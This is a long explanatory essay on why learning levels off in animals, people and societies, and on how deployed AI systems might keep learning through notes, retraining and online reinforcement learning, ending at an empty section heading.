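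Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee, went to live with a family in New York when he was about two weeks old. He later moved to a large house with resident trainers, and he had lessons in a classroom at Columbia University three to five times a week. His teachers used American Sign Language and moulded his hands into the right shapes. During sessions they whispered what he signed into a cassette recorder. They counted a sign as learned only after three observers had independently seen him use it unprompted and he had used it unprompted on five days in a row. By September 1977, when he was nearly four, he had learned 125 signs.

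Between the ages of 18 and 35 months, Nim produced 19,203 recorded combinations of two or more signs, in 5,235 different sequences. They seemed to have some structure, since in two-sign combinations he put "more" first 974 times and second only 124 times. Terrace and colleagues checked whether he simply liked to put certain kinds of sign first and others last, but such habits barely predicted which pairs he made.

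But his combinations did not get longer. Over the last 19 months of the project, their average length fluctuated between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, while his vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125. Terrace and colleagues compared this with records of hearing and deaf children, including the slowest normal growth they could find in a speaking child. All the children started at about Nim's level and went on to produce longer utterances.

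When Nim strung more signs together, he rarely added information. A child might go from "sit chair" to "sit daddy chair", which specifies whose chair it is or who should sit. Nim's most common two-sign combination was "play me", and his most common three-sign combination was "play me Nim". His longest combination had 16 signs, almost all of them "give", "orange", "me" and "eat", repeated in varying order.

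Videotapes then cast doubt on even Nim's apparent grammar by showing how often he copied his teachers. In three and a half hours of recordings, 39 percent of his utterances that directly followed a teacher's only repeated some or all of the teacher's signs. The figure for children at a similar stage was 18 percent, and it fell to 2 percent as they grew. Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in about 70 percent of the utterances examined, usually because he had interrupted. Neither his teachers nor expert signers who watched him had noticed how much he was copying.

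Terrace and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence that apes can make sentences. Terrace later argued in *Why Chimpanzees Can’t Learn Language* that chimpanzees can't even learn words, because they use signs to get rewards and never simply to name things. Petitto thought by stricter standards Nim knew about 25 signs rather than 125, though others who had looked after him disagreed.

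The strongest objection is that Nim had a poor education. Sixty temporary volunteers taught him over the years, and not all were fluent in sign language. He became more upset each time people left, and new teachers found it harder to hold his attention. The project ended because Terrace could not afford enough qualified permanent staff. The average number of signs was also an imperfect measure, since one sign can express what takes several words in speech. Nobody had established how well it tracks progress in a signed language.

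Poor teaching probably doesn't fully explain why Nim failed to learn sentences. Films of three other signing apes, taught by different people, showed the same dependence on the teacher, although the films were short and edited. Nim was also still learning new signs from his teachers.

Another possible explanation is a limited memory for order. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023) reports that bonobos, like other tested animals, had difficulty learning to tell short sequences apart. Longer sequences quickly require much more training, and *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) treats this problem as basic to animal behaviour. With 125 signs there are 15,625 possible ordered pairs, counting repeats, and nearly two million possible triples. A child who learns a grammatical rule can use it in thousands of sentences, but an animal that had to learn each sequence separately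 would not live long enough to learn them all.

Nim's plateau therefore looks like a learner ceiling, because children passed it. It doesn't show whether he lacked memory, motivation or a way of learning that children have. It also appeared in only one measure, while his vocabulary grew steadily.

### Six reasons for levelling off

The simplest reason is that the animal has mastered the task. In one experiment, nine goats learned to get food out of a box in two steps. *Goats excel at learning and remembering a highly novel cognitive task* reports that about a month later they all did it on the first attempt, in 36 seconds on average. After another nine or ten months, the eight goats that took a second test averaged 39 seconds. A goat that can open the box may get a little faster, but it has nothing else to learn about the task.

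An animal may also stop improving because it already gets the reward, even though it could do better. Adult male zebra finches sing a song that barely changes, and the pitch of each syllable stays about the same from day to day. *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning* (2025) tested 18 of them by playing a burst of loud noise whenever a chosen syllable fell on the wrong side of a pitch threshold. The threshold was reset every night according to how the bird had sung that day. The birds moved their pitch further and further, up or down as required. They had kept their pitch stable while it worked, and could change it when it stopped working.

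Even a well-practised birdsong retains the small variations needed for learning by trial and error. In *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, Tumer and Brainard (2007) proposed that the variations serve this purpose, and tested the idea in adult Bengalese finches. If a slightly higher note brings a better result, the bird can sing it more often. Nim may also have stopped improving partly because he had no reward for it. His teachers never required him to combine signs, and a single sign could get him a banana. However, children's sentences grow longer even though nobody rewards them for each word.

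Sometimes an animal stops improving because its body or senses impose a limit that more practice would not remove. Young swamp sparrows learn trills by imitating adults. When they hear sped-up recordings, many sing a slower version, or sing at full speed in short bursts with silent gaps between them. Biologists first suspected that the birds could not move their vocal muscles fast enough. Later brain recordings suggested that hearing may also contribute, because neurons that respond to every note of a normal trill did not respond to every note of a fast one.

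The brain may also run out of capacity. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) spent three years looking for this limit in two pigeons. A bird saw a picture and had to choose the feeder on its left or right. The researchers had randomly assigned a correct side to each picture, so the bird could succeed only by memorising every one. Once a pigeon had learned a set of 20 or 30 pictures, the researchers added them to a growing pool of old ones and started the next set.

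By the end, the pigeon Linus chose correctly on 73 percent of the 1,825 old pictures. Some of those choices were lucky guesses. If a bird remembers a share *m* of the pictures and guesses the rest, it is right on *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 of them, so 73 percent correct means *m* is 46 percent, or about 840 pictures. Over the final six months, the estimates averaged 822 pictures for Linus and 845 for the other bird, and they stayed roughly level even though both birds kept learning new sets.

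The pigeons learned the last 15 sets as quickly as the first 15. Like the delivery robot with room for only 1,000 addresses, they kept learning, but the total number of pictures they remembered stopped growing. Cook and colleagues did not conclude that the pigeons' brains were full. The pictures may have become harder to tell apart as the pool grew, old memories may have decayed or interfered with each other, or the birds may have partially remembered many more pictures. The limit also differs between species, since baboons given an equivalent task memorised at least 3,500 pictures without reaching a limit.

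Age can also reduce plasticity, the brain's capacity to learn. A male zebra finch learns his song from an adult, and he can memorise it only between about 30 and 65 days after hatching, a window biologists call a critical period. *Chromatin Profiling Reveals Distinct Male and Female Trajectories for Developmental Learning Potential* (2025) points out that he still hears adult males sing after that, but his ability to learn from them changes. According to *Learning as the unifying mechanism of psychedelic action* (2025), neurons that inhibit other neurons mature towards the end of a critical period, and molecular "brakes" stabilise the connections that have formed.

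Researchers can partly release those brakes. In *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period*, Heim, Mendoza and colleagues (2024) altered adult finches so that light would silence inhibitory neurons in a song-control area of the brain. For four weeks they played the birds an unfamiliar song 200 times a day and switched the light on each time. Four weeks after the treatment ended, each of the six birds had two to seven new syllables, and its old song was intact. None of the four control birds had added any syllables.

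However, the new syllables were not copies of the ones the birds had heard. In a related test with a drug that blocks inhibition, two of four birds produced new syllables without hearing any recording. Lifting inhibition lets an adult finch sing something new, but Heim and colleagues did not restore its youthful ability to imitate a teacher.

Some species never lose this ability. Mockingbirds can imitate new sounds throughout their lives (*Song Preference in Female and Juvenile Songbirds*). Budgerigars learn each other's calls when they join a new flock. In *Persistent vocal learning in an aging open-ended learner*, Moussaoui, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) tested whether age affects this learning by putting groups of four unfamiliar males together. Males aged three or more changed their calls and converged on shared ones as much as males under a year old, although captive budgerigars live only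 about four and a half years on average. The older birds had smaller repertoires, and only eight of them called enough to be measured, so the study could have missed a modest decline, but not a complete loss of learning like the zebra finch's.

Finally, animals age and die. *Age affects pigeons’ (Columba livia) memory capacity* reports that some older pigeons can remember only shorter sequences than younger ones. When a pigeon dies, what it learned about 830 pictures is lost, except for anything other animals picked up by watching it.

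### Why evolution may favour stopping

Learning uses an animal's time and energy and can put it in danger. The brain tissue that stores memories needs energy from food. *A Cost of Long-Term Memory in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2005) found that fruit flies were less able to survive drying out after training that produces long-term memory. A bird practising a new way to open seeds has less time to eat, and an animal that tries unfamiliar berries may poison itself.

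Because each practice session adds less skill than the last, these drawbacks can make it best to stop well below the ceiling. Suppose that a bird's skill follows the Rescorla-Wagner curve, with each session closing 20 percent of the remaining gap to full skill, and that the bird gives up as much food per session as 3 percent of full skill would bring in over the rest of its life. The ninth session adds 3.4 percent of full skill, but the tenth adds only 2.7 percent, so the bird does best to stop after nine, at 87 percent of the ceiling. If it had half as long to live, the same skill would bring in half as much food, and it should stop after six sessions, at 74 percent.

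Continuing to learn can also damage what an animal already knows. When researchers distorted how adult zebra finches heard their own singing, the birds' songs slowly deteriorated, with stutters and lost syllables. The songs recovered after the birds could hear themselves normally again. An adult bird that still learned as readily as a chick might lose a good song by living near a noisy neighbour.

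If these drawbacks explain why learning stops, it should continue in species that keep needing it. This is true of budgerigars, which need new calls whenever their flock's membership changes, whereas a zebra finch can use one song for life. Two species are weak evidence, and biologists can invent an evolutionary explanation for almost any trait. But the budgerigar shows that a brain weighing a couple of grams can keep learning new sounds into old age, so not every brain has to stop learning early as the finch's does.

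### Which of these limits would bind an AI?

Death is the easiest limit for an AI to avoid. Its developers can copy a trained network exactly, so what it has learned can outlast any particular machine. Copying also makes more practice worthwhile. If a thousand systems could use what one of them learned, each session in the bird's example would bring a thousand times the benefit for the same effort. Practice would then stay worthwhile until the fortieth session, when the AI would be at 99.99 percent of the ceiling, closer than the bird gets but still not past it.

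Artificial networks have no critical period set by genes, but they can lose plasticity for other reasons, and they can overwrite old skills while learning new ones. They therefore share the finch's problem of staying able to learn without losing the song it already knows.

Engineers can relax the limits of a machine's body and senses by giving it a faster motor or a better microphone, which they can't do for an animal. But an AI learning chemistry still depends on instruments that measure some things and miss others, and practice can't overcome the instruments' limits.

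Any network of a fixed size can store only so much. The owners of an AI can add memory, but the pigeons may have struggled partly because they had trouble telling 1,800 pictures apart, and more storage alone doesn't solve that. An AI with a million notes from past jobs has to find the relevant ones and work out which of several similar notes applies.

An AI stops improving once it has mastered the task, just as a goat does. It can also stop because it is already getting the reward, which may be the more serious limit because it can happen far below the best performance the task allows. A customer-service AI that learns from whether customers say they are satisfied has no reason to improve once nearly all of them do, even if it could solve their problems in half the time. The finches kept changing because someone moved the threshold every night. Doing the same for an AI means repeatedly defining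 what would be better than its current performance and recognising it when it occurs. That is easy for the pitch of a note but much harder for something like medical research, especially once the AI is better at the work than the people setting the thresholds.

### Must every learning algorithm level off?

In most of these cases, something other than the learning algorithm stopped the improvement, and several of the animals improved again when the circumstances changed. The finches shifted their pitch once there was a penalty for keeping it, and the pigeons learned new pictures at full speed after three years. These cases therefore don't show that every learning algorithm must level off. Evolution also never selected an animal for improving without end, so the absence of such an animal is only weak evidence that engineers couldn't build a system that does.

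Some animals stop improving for reasons other than their bodies or short lives. A bird that lived for a thousand years would still stop improving at a task once it had mastered it, and so would a machine. Nim the chimpanzee is the hardest case to explain if experience alone is enough. He was young, healthy, still learning signs and living among people who used them, yet he didn't progress to longer sentences as children do. If the cause was something missing from the way chimpanzees learn, more years of lessons would have taught him more signs but no sentences. An AI could get stuck in the same way if its algorithm couldn't learn some ability, however much it improved at others.

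Researchers disagree about what separates a chimpanzee from a child. One view is that both brains run much the same learning algorithm, but the human brain has more capacity, and people got so far ahead because language let them accumulate earlier generations' discoveries. Another is that people can do things other animals can't, such as hear the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out a good strategy before playing it. Nim's upbringing is some evidence against the first view, because he grew up around a language and didn't learn it. But his brain was about a third the size of a human's and his teachers kept leaving, so his failure could be due to a smaller brain or disrupted teaching rather than a different algorithm.

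## Do people escape the plateau, alone or through culture?

Psychology's first famous learning plateau came from research on telegraphy in the 1890s. William Lowe Bryan of Indiana University and Noble Harter, who knew the trade from experience, studied how people learn Morse code. Harter questioned 37 working operators, of whom seven were experts and eight had barely enough skill to keep their jobs. The two also tested students every week. Their first paper, *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (Bryan and Harter, 1897), reported that a student's sending speed rose smoothly. Receiving speed rose, stayed just below the rate required for a main-line job for weeks, and then rose again.

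Two years later, Bryan and Harter (1899), in *Studies on the Telegraphic Language*, explained the plateau with a "hierarchy of habits". A beginner listens for letters. As the letters become automatic, the student starts to hear whole words, and later phrases. The plateau comes when a student has little more to gain from hearing letters and words, but still has to attend to them too closely to hear phrases. Experts could write down one part of a message while listening to another. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) puts the lag at 15 to 20 words.

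Bryan and Harter's curves came from only a few students, and later researchers had trouble finding the plateau again. In 1958 the psychologist Fred Keller called it a phantom. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, say that plateaus tend to disappear when learners can rest and when their first instructions include the best method. If good teaching removes a plateau, it was caused by a poor method rather than a limit in the student's brain.

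### Ten million cigars

The best-known evidence that people can keep improving for years comes from a cigar factory. In 1959 the British psychologist Edward Crossman published the working times of ten women who operated cigar-making machines and whose experience varied widely. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, re-examined his original work and found that times were still falling very slightly beyond ten million cigars.

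Rosenbaum and Janczyk report that the times had not levelled off, although later accounts often say that the speed of the machine finally stopped the improvement. A machine must still set some limit, and Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, found that industrial work improves faster with experience when people set the pace than when machines do. The times also come from comparing different women, not from following each one through her career. If slow workers tended to quit, the most experienced would be the fastest even if nobody had improved.

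Crossman thought that people improve at such work by trial and error. A worker's method varies a little from one cigar to the next, and she becomes more likely to repeat the quicker variations. A simplified version shows why progress slows. Suppose someone keeps trying methods at random from an endless stock and remembers the quickest. After *n* tries, each is equally likely to be the quickest, so the latest has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record. Adding up these chances gives an average of between seven and eight records in the first thousand tries and only about seven more in the next 999,000.

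In this model, improvement never stops but soon becomes too rare to notice. Real people can do better because they can think of a kind of method that was not in the stock.

### Breaking a plateau with a new method

Chase and Ericsson's student S.F. escaped a plateau in his memory for digits. Most people can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once, and so could S.F. at first. He was a long-distance runner and began to remember groups of digits as running times. After two years of practice he could repeat 79. His method had raised a limit that looked like a fixed property of his brain, but only for digits, since his span for letters was still seven.

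Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, looked for strategy discoveries in the video game Space Fortress. Nine students each played 248 five-minute games. Their average score rose along a smooth curve that matched none of the nine. The individual scores stayed flat for a while, dipped and then rose sharply. The smooth curve for a group of pigeons can likewise hide birds that learn in one jump.

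In the game, a player steers a ship and tries to destroy a fortress. Ten well-spaced hits make the fortress vulnerable, and two quick shots then destroy it. Mines keep appearing and chasing the ship, and the fortress can't be harmed while one is on the screen. One player's score was flat from the 15th hour of play to the 18th, fell in the 19th and rose sharply in the 20th. In the 19th hour the player flew and aimed worse than before, yet destroyed as many fortresses and mines. Destefano and Gray infer that the player was practising a new flight path that suited a better strategy, which was to make the fortress vulnerable, wait for the next mine, shoot it, and then destroy the fortress immediately.

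Some experiments failed. The same player had earlier tried destroying the fortress so quickly that no mine had time to appear, but scored about a fifth less than usual and gave up the idea after one game. Another player discovered after about 25 hours that it helps to stop one hit short of making the fortress vulnerable, because 70 percent of mines are "friendly" and shooting one supplies the missing hit. Players found strategies that the game's designers had not anticipated.

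Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, reanalysed two classic studies of individuals and also found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. They interpret a dip as a sign that someone is testing a new method, and a leap as a sign that it has worked. But people also score badly when they are tired or distracted, so a dip alone is weak evidence of a new method. Destefano and Gray have stronger evidence because they could check the game's records to see what the player had started doing differently.

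Many people never look for a new method. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a review article, describes an earlier generation's worry that experts settle at a stable level well below their best. Someone who uses a program every day may keep the slow commands she learned first, because learning better ones would delay today's work. Some researchers blamed the programs' design, while others blamed training and recommended deliberate practice, which concentrates on a person's weaknesses. The zebra finches similarly kept the same pitch for as long as it worked.

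### The dispute over the shape of the curve

Psychologists have fitted two formulas to records of practice. Let *T* be the time a task takes on trial number *N*. The power law and the exponential law are

*T* = *c* + *aN*^(−*r*)  and  *T* = *c* + *ae*^(−*rN*),

where *c* is the time the task would take after unlimited practice, *a* sets how much time practice can save, and *r* sets how quickly it does so.

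Under the exponential law, every trial removes the same share of the time that practice can still save, just as every ring of the bell closed the same share of the gap for Rescorla and Wagner's dog. Under the power law, this share shrinks with practice, and by the hundredth trial it is about a hundredth of what it was at the first. If *r* is 0.01, an exponential learner has made 99 percent of the possible savings after about 460 trials and 99.9 percent after about 690. A power-law learner with an *r* of 0.5 needs 10,000 trials to reach 99 percent and a million to reach 99.9 percent.

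In 1981 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the formulas on 15 experiments, ranging from motor skills to problem solving, and the power law fitted better in all of them. In *Learning by Chunking*, Rosenbloom and Newell (1982) proposed a mechanism in which a learner stores familiar combinations, or chunks, and later handles each one as a single unit, the way a telegraph operator comes to hear words instead of letters.

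Larger chunks save more time but come up less often. In one test task, a person sees some of ten lights come on and presses the matching keys. There are 1,023 possible patterns. A chunk for two particular lights being on is useful in about a quarter of the trials, whereas a chunk for one complete pattern is useful in one trial out of 1,023. Improvement therefore slows, but it can continue long after the person has stopped making mistakes.

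Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each experiment's data across participants. In 2000 the psychologists Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted the curves separately for each person and condition in 17 sets of data. The exponential law fit better than the power law in most cases, and they proposed abandoning the power law.

According to *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, an extensive simulation study found that averages of exponential curves can follow a power law. Suppose a fast learner closes half of the remaining gap in every session, and a slow learner closes 5 percent. In the first session, their average gap shrinks by 27.5 percent. By the eleventh, the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, so the average gap shrinks by only about 5 percent. Learning seems to have slowed, although each person still closes the same share of their remaining gap in every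 session.

The exponential law might also have done better only because it is flexible enough to fit more kinds of data. Evans and colleagues, who include all three critics of the power law, checked this by reanalysing the 17 data sets with a method that accounts for differences in flexibility. They also added delayed versions of both laws, in which learning starts slowly. An exponential form did best in 15 of the sets. The delayed power law did best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power law did best in none.

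Both formulas contain *c*, so the power law also has a limit if *c* is above zero, although Rosenbaum and Janczyk describe only the exponential as having a preset limit. If *c* is zero, the time per task keeps falling towards zero, and the number of tasks the person could do in an hour grows without a ceiling. A record that fits a power law therefore shows by itself only that the person has not come close to a ceiling yet, and there may still be one.

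The choice of formula still makes a large difference to the estimated limit. Evans and colleagues give the example of one person learning a complex sequence of key presses. The exponential law predicts that after unlimited practice the sequence would take about 1.7 seconds. The power law predicts 0.11 seconds, which is implausibly fast for several key presses. The evidence from individuals suggests that someone who repeats one task with one method usually approaches a limit fairly soon.

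That conclusion is less discouraging than it sounds, because each method can have its own limit and people can switch methods. In one experiment, people checked sums such as F + 9 = O, which is true because O is nine letters after F. They counted through the alphabet at first and later remembered the answers. Evans and colleagues report that 71 percent of the practice records from this experiment had a sudden transition. These laws also describe only speed, and Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who practises a slow movement for years isn't trying to play it faster.

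An individual can escape one plateau after another by changing methods. S.F. went from recalling seven digits to recalling 79, and telegraph operators went from hearing letters to hearing whole phrases. But someone working alone has to discover each new method, and can find only so many in a lifetime.

### How culture accumulates

S.F. spent part of his two years inventing his method. When researchers taught it to another runner, D.D., his span also increased substantially, and he didn't have to invent anything. Cumulative culture is this process repeated over generations, and it gives people knowledge that none of them could have discovered alone. A carpenter who learns to use a steel saw benefits from thousands of years of work on metals.

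Organisations also accumulate knowledge. Hirschmann describes a learning curve that aircraft makers found for fighters, bombers and transport planes, in which each doubling of the number built cut the labour per plane to about 80 percent of its previous level. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th about 10,700. Workers come and go during a production run that long, but the factory keeps its better tools, layouts and instructions.

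A society can reach a plateau too, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each generation makes ten discoveries of its own and also learns a share *s* of what the previous generation knew. With *K*ₙ for the number of things generation *n* knows,

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *sK*ₙ + 10.

If each generation discovers ten things and passes none of them on, every generation knows ten things. If half of what a generation knows survives, the total levels off at 20, because by then each generation loses as much as it discovers. If 90 percent survives, it levels off at 100, and if 99 percent survives, at 1,000. The total grows without limit only if nothing is lost or if later generations discover more than earlier ones did.

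In the model, better teaching that raises *s* from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit tenfold, even though each generation is no cleverer than before. Real societies have raised *s* with language, writing and printing. They have also made more discoveries, because there are more people and because old discoveries such as the microscope lead to new ones. But a society's knowledge is still limited by how much its people can learn and the records they can use. No one can now learn all of science, so people specialise.

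### Can animals learn what they could not discover?

Many animals copy each other, so social learning alone does not set people apart. Biologists long suspected that animals learn from others only what they could have worked out alone. If so, their culture could never take them beyond what an individual could discover. Two experiments published in 2024 tested this idea.

Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that opened in two steps. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned the lid and uncovered sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward by itself. Bees that had access to the box for up to 24 days without a demonstrator never learned to open it. The researchers could train a few bees only by adding a temporary reward after the first step. They then paired each trained bee with an untrained one, and a third of the untrained bees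 learned both steps without ever being rewarded for the first.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. The chimpanzees could get peanuts from a machine by fetching a wooden ball, holding open a drawer, putting the ball inside and pushing the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then taught one member of each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the next three months.

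Both experiments count against the idea that animals can copy only what they could have found out alone, though a longer trial with more animals might have produced a bee or chimpanzee that solved the puzzle by itself. In both experiments, people supplied the solution, and the animals passed on a skill that none had worked out alone. But no animal improved the skill and passed on the better version. In terms of the model, bees and chimpanzees can keep some of what others know, but they may lose too much of it, or add too little, for the total to grow.

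### The argument from human history

Human culture has grown far beyond that point, and Byrnes sees this as evidence that an open-ended learning algorithm exists. People a hundred thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today. Humans have since invented farming, science and computers without anyone redesigning their brains or a more advanced species teaching them. Byrnes reasons that if a brain can run such an algorithm, a machine could too.

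In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to using this history as a forecast. He was answering people who expect AI capabilities to shoot up suddenly, as human capabilities did after a long period of slow evolution. He attributes the human rise to culture. In other species, each generation learns a great deal, but almost all of it is lost when that generation dies. Only genetic changes carry over, and those accumulate very slowly. Once people could pass on some of what they had learned, they no longer had to wait for evolution.

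Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than biological evolution. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster. This assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody knows how to measure. Much of what people learn, such as how to walk, is also the same in every generation. The exact ratio therefore means little, but culture has changed human abilities much faster than genes have.

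Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste. To discard learning as evolution does, a developer would have to let a system learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to its starting design and begin again. Developers instead put most of their computing power into training one large model. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so recovering that work would not help much.

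Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen through AIs doing AI research or deliberately collecting new training data. An AI might, for example, run biological experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to produce a smaller jump than culture did. Collecting new data is a form of learning from the world, so Pope and Byrnes are closer than they first appear. But Pope rejects human history as a precedent for a sudden jump, while Byrnes uses it to show that such learning can go very far.

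### A brain or a society?

Byrnes's argument depends on whether individual brains or societies have been improving. A baby born today starts with about as little knowledge as one born 50,000 years ago. Each person learns quickly in childhood, more slowly later, and then dies. A baby from 50,000 years ago could probably learn to write software if it grew up in a modern city. If a modern child somehow survived alone on an island, it would reinvent almost nothing. Societies have accumulated knowledge over generations, and no individual brain has ever shown improvement on that scale.

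Societies have also changed how people learn, by inventing writing, schools and controlled experiments. The number of people grew from a few million before farming to more than eight billion, which is the equivalent of adding computing power. Because knowledge and population grew while methods of learning improved, we can't tell from human history what a fixed algorithm would have achieved with a fixed number of learners.

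Byrnes has a good answer to part of this. People invented writing and schools with the brains they already had, so an unchanged algorithm can produce better methods of learning, as Turing's comparison with a constitution suggests. Population growth is harder to dismiss because, as Hall points out, a community can try many approaches and keep those that work.

Pope's reply is weaker for what happens after an AI is deployed. By default, a language model loses what it learns in a conversation, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. Developers can recover some of this knowledge by training later models on records of earlier work. The gain would probably be much smaller than the one culture brought, because a model already gets most of its knowledge from the writings of earlier people. But the loss means that AI systems have not yet used everything they could learn, and Pope's point about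 training costs does not cover what remains unused.

Culture also helps only a learner that can make use of it. Nim the chimpanzee lived among people who signed to him every day and still didn't learn to make sentences. In Pope's own account, human brains improved gradually until culture could take hold, and knowledge then grew much faster. A small change in what a learner could keep and pass on may therefore have had very large effects. If today's AI systems lack a comparable ability, adding it could have a disproportionately large effect, but we can't tell from human history whether they lack one.

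An AI that learned as people do might resemble a society more than a person, because many copies could try different methods and share what they learned. A single copy would be more like a person who lived for thousands of years, and nobody knows whether such a person would keep finding new methods or settle into old ones.

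## How could an AI keep learning after it is deployed, and what goes wrong?

The simplest way for a deployed AI to learn is to keep notes. Software saves to a file what a user tells a language model, and later copies the relevant parts into the model's context, the text that the model can take in at once. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

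Notes preserve whatever someone can put into words, and the model can use them in any task where it recognises that they apply. Skills that are hard to describe get lost. Patel gives the example of a saxophone teacher who sends a student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those instructions alone. Notes can also leave out something important. Patel complained that a coding assistant would undo an improvement from earlier in the same session because a summary had omitted the reason for it.

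The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that an AI's user has options the saxophone teacher lacks. The notes can be very long, the user can send in the same student in the same state as often as needed, and the student can write programs to do the hard parts.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that stored lessons from feedback while their weights stayed frozen. On 24 of its tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without stored lessons and 22 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13 to 19. Even with the lessons, both models failed in most attempts.

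### Retraining on past work

Developers can also update a model's weights using records of its deployed work. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes doing this in rounds. The developer collects the records, including feedback such as error messages, and extracts general lessons from them as text. The developer then trains those lessons into the weights and deploys the improved model, which produces better records for the next round. The method needs no numerical reward or human labels.

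A lesson stored in the weights can affect tasks that no note covers, because the model uses the same weights for everything. But a bad lesson is harder to remove than a bad note, because a developer would have to find it among billions of weights.

Companies have begun to sell this kind of retraining. Inc. Russia reports that customers of Trajectory, an 18-person startup, connect an open model to their workplace software, and Trajectory's platform retrains the model on feedback about its work. The founders compare today's models to bright graduates in their first job, and say the economy pays more for thirty years of experience. Two customers use the platform to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses, but Inc. Russia doesn't report how much the models improved.

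Better measurements exist for a narrower task, predicting maintenance needs in a factory. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. The factory kept introducing new product configurations, 25 in all, and the prediction models had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data.

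### Learning from users within hours

Among deployed language models, the best-documented examples of frequent weight updates come from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

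0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor released an updated version to users every two hours or so and trained the next version on their responses.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when to suggest nothing, which is useful but doesn't mean it got better at programming.

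Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version about every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version to catch any decline. In comparisons run on real users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent.

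These gains are modest for such an enormous amount of feedback, and a single comparison can't show whether they would continue for a year. The method also learns what suits users in general, so one programmer's preferences are mostly averaged out. Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions for particular organisations. Although Cursor updates its model several times a day, it still relied on conventional training before release for its next big improvement. When it released Composer 2.5 in May, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new training methods, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

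### How new lessons overwrite old ones

A network trained only on new material can quickly lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Suppose it answers question 1 with *a* + *b*, where the right answer is 2, and question 2 with *a* alone, where the right answer is 3. It has already learned to answer question 1, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Training it only on question 2 then raises *a* to 3, which changes its answer to question 1 from 2 to 4.

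The network could have answered both questions correctly with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. But question 2 doesn't involve *b*, so training on it alone never changes *b*. A large language model has billions of weights, and each contributes to many skills, so training on one skill can disturb others that nobody is checking.

The most direct remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This works in the two-weight network, but the developer has to keep the old data and continue training on it, and Bosch's machines produced too much data for that. Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or freeze the original network and train a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small corrections but can't turn the cookbook into a manual on an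 unrelated subject.

Google researchers have tried to design networks that keep learning without forgetting what they already know. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main network stays frozen. Their Nested Learning method makes some of a network's weights change quickly and others slowly, so new information doesn't have to disturb old knowledge immediately. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard models on several tests. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. The tests didn't measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings.

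### How a network loses the ability to learn

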